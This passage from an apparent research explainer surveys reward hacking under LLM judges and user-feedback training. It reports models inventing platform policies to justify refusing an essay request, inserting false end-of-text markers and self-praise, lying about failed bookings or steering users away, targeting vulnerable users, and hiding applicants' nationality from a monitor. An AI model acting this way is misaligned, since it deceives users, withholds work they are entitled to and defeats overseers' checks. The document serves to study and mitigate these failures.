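The high scores came from refusing requests and adding text that falsely justified the refusal. The gold-standard judge gave a 9 to one such response from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note saying that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that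 banned exactly what the user had asked for.

Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The two other starting models didn't do as well on this benchmark. Both judges that were fooled date from 2025, so newer ones may detect this particular trick.

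The reasoning judges may have worked so well because they copied the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. A policy that learned to fool a small reasoning judge could then fool the larger gold-standard judge too. If so, a second language model is a less reliable check when it has the same weaknesses as the first.

Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which each response's reward was its win rate against the others in its group, so the references came from the current policy, as in the drift example. They tracked progress by comparing the model with GPT-4o.

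A non-reasoning judge that agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of pairs again led to severe reward hacking. The Llama model trained with a reasoning judge that agreed on 94.8% did well under the gold-standard judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's much stronger o3.

This model had also learned to cheat. Its responses contained false end-of-text markers, praise for themselves, and extra requirements presented as if the user had asked for them. The extra requirements exploited the comparison between responses. The response that added them also met them, but the competing response, written without knowledge of them, usually didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as real and mark the competing response down.

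### Habits that spread through every response

A model can exploit a judge without outright deception. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. Both learned from Bradley-Terry reward models based on human preferences, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses.

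In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on an outside benchmark first improved and then declined. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and can describe one new undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every response for the habits on the list. The reward becomes

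r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the response)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. The system removes a habit from the list once none of the sampled responses show it.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged these counselling results, so the gain could have reflected its particular preferences. But the final gain was even larger under a different judge, Kimi-K3, whose scores rose from 3.54 to 4.06.

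Penalties work best when they are introduced early, because a penalty that applies to every response in a group cancels out, just as a bonus does. If 98% of responses have a habit, about 72% of groups of 16 will consist entirely of responses that have it. In those groups, neither the reward model's bonus nor the penalty has any effect. Once every response has the habit, comparisons within a group can't remove it.

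Baldo and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, the counselling model replied up to four times to a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect phrases repeated from earlier in the conversation. In the second, they retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new pairs that marked the known habits as worse. In both cases, the benchmark score still rose and then fell. With the retrained reward model, the counselling model mostly developed new habits that exploited the reward model, although the reward model's accuracy on test pairs was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%.

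Developers can also screen judges for weaknesses before training. To help with this, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known tricks a policy learns when it trains against a particular judge. The retraining results suggest that screening won't find every problem, since fixing known weaknesses led the policy to new ones.

### When the model changes the user instead

Whole interactions create another risk, because the model can influence the user before the judge gives its verdict. Both rollouts start with the same user, so an initial bad mood affects both equally. But the user's mood at the end depends partly on what the model wrote, so it can differ between the rollouts and affect the verdict.

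Suppose a support assistant can't fix a router. In one conversation, it admits this, and the user leaves annoyed. In another, it begins by telling the user that faults like this are normal and not worth fixing, and the user thanks it. A judge that relies on the user's last message might prefer the second conversation 80% of the time.

If the snapshot produces each kind of conversation half the time, the misleading kind has a win rate of 0.65. Training then reinforces the message that lowered the user's expectations. A value function makes this worse because it credits that specific message with raising the expected verdict. More precise credit assignment can therefore help a model learn both to ask useful questions and to manipulate people.

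Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what models learn from users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The training method treats each conversation as a separate good or bad example instead of comparing pairs. There were four settings:

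| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
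| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The advice setting most closely matches the risk in whole interactions because the user acts on the chatbot's first message and then rates the conversation based on what happened. The chatbot learned to make the harmful choice more likely because users who enjoyed that choice gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these reactions are unrealistic for most users.

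They therefore also tested therapy-style conversations in which most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. With so few vulnerable users, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training. Comparing rollouts from the same input wouldn't prevent this targeting, because it would compare each vulnerable user's conversations only with one another.

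Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned a form of deception that was harder to detect. It steered users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in bad weather.

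A judge that sees the tool's results, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, could notice a failed booking that a customer usually can't detect. But the filtering results suggest that such a judge might still miss the subtler steering.

These experiments used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour than the shorter runs. The results show that models can learn to manipulate simulated users, but not that longer conversations make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues expect longer conversations to make it worse as training methods improve. They also cite Wen and others, who found in work with real raters that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

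### Whole interactions or one step at a time?

The reason to judge whole interactions is that some evidence about an action arrives only later, such as whether a clarifying question helped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that rewarding an action for what happens later also creates an incentive to set up those later rewards in ways people can't recognise as harmful.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each action is trained to achieve:

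Ordinary training: maximise the reward now + the expected rewards from later steps

MONA: maximise the reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. For example, an overseer can approve of a clarifying question because it seems likely to help. If the question later puts the user in a good mood and raises the final rating, the higher rating isn't used to reward the question. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

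In a test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made bad code easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same feedback and differed only in that the reward for the code did not train the test-writing step. It earned a lower measured reward but produced better code.

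In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the wording, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, changing the stated nationality didn't affect the decisions.

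Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated the approval. They had a frozen policy continue from each rewritten application and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewriting. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen policy through the tone of the summary.

This result matters for methods that use snapshots to assign credit. REFUEL, for example, updates one message at a time but scores it by playing the conversation to the end, so unlike under MONA, the message gets credit for its effect on everything that follows. Under MONA, a judge could compare two possible next messages from the same history, but it would have to choose without seeing any continuation.

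Forgoing that evidence can make the model less useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first thought was a mistake. Training that depended on their approval would probably never have produced it. In Lang and colleagues' teaching experiments, training on complete conversations also beat training on a judge's predictions about single messages. Those predictions resemble a MONA overseer's approval. But the experiments didn't measure whether the teachers manipulated students.

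Defenders of MONA can answer that the predictions needn't be very accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid game in which an agent could earn extra reward by blocking the camera meant to watch it. When they added errors to the approval, the agent sometimes needed to look more than one step ahead to do its task well. Even with large errors, some planning horizon gave strong performance without tampering, but the tampering returned at longer horizons. Developers can therefore choose an intermediate horizon, such as counting the next two turns but not the final rating.

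Outcomes are also weaker evidence when a language model plays the user. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, training on whole conversations with simulated users did worse than training on single turns from real conversations. If the simulated user's reactions are unrealistic, the model may learn less from observing them than from a careful prediction.

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to deceive within a single message. Two of the four settings in the user-feedback experiments involved only one reply, so MONA would have had no later rewards to ignore. To address this kind of flattery, Liang and others proposed in 2025 to show overseers a simulation of an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes encourages deception over several steps, which is harder to detect. They prefer to keep the overseer's judgment independent of outcomes and catch bad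 individual messages by other methods.

MONA's developers designed it for future models whose plans people may not be able to understand. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring. But they warn that ordinary training can teach a model to evade a monitor if the monitor's verdicts affect the model's reward. The booking chatbot that learned to get past the filter was a mild early case of this.
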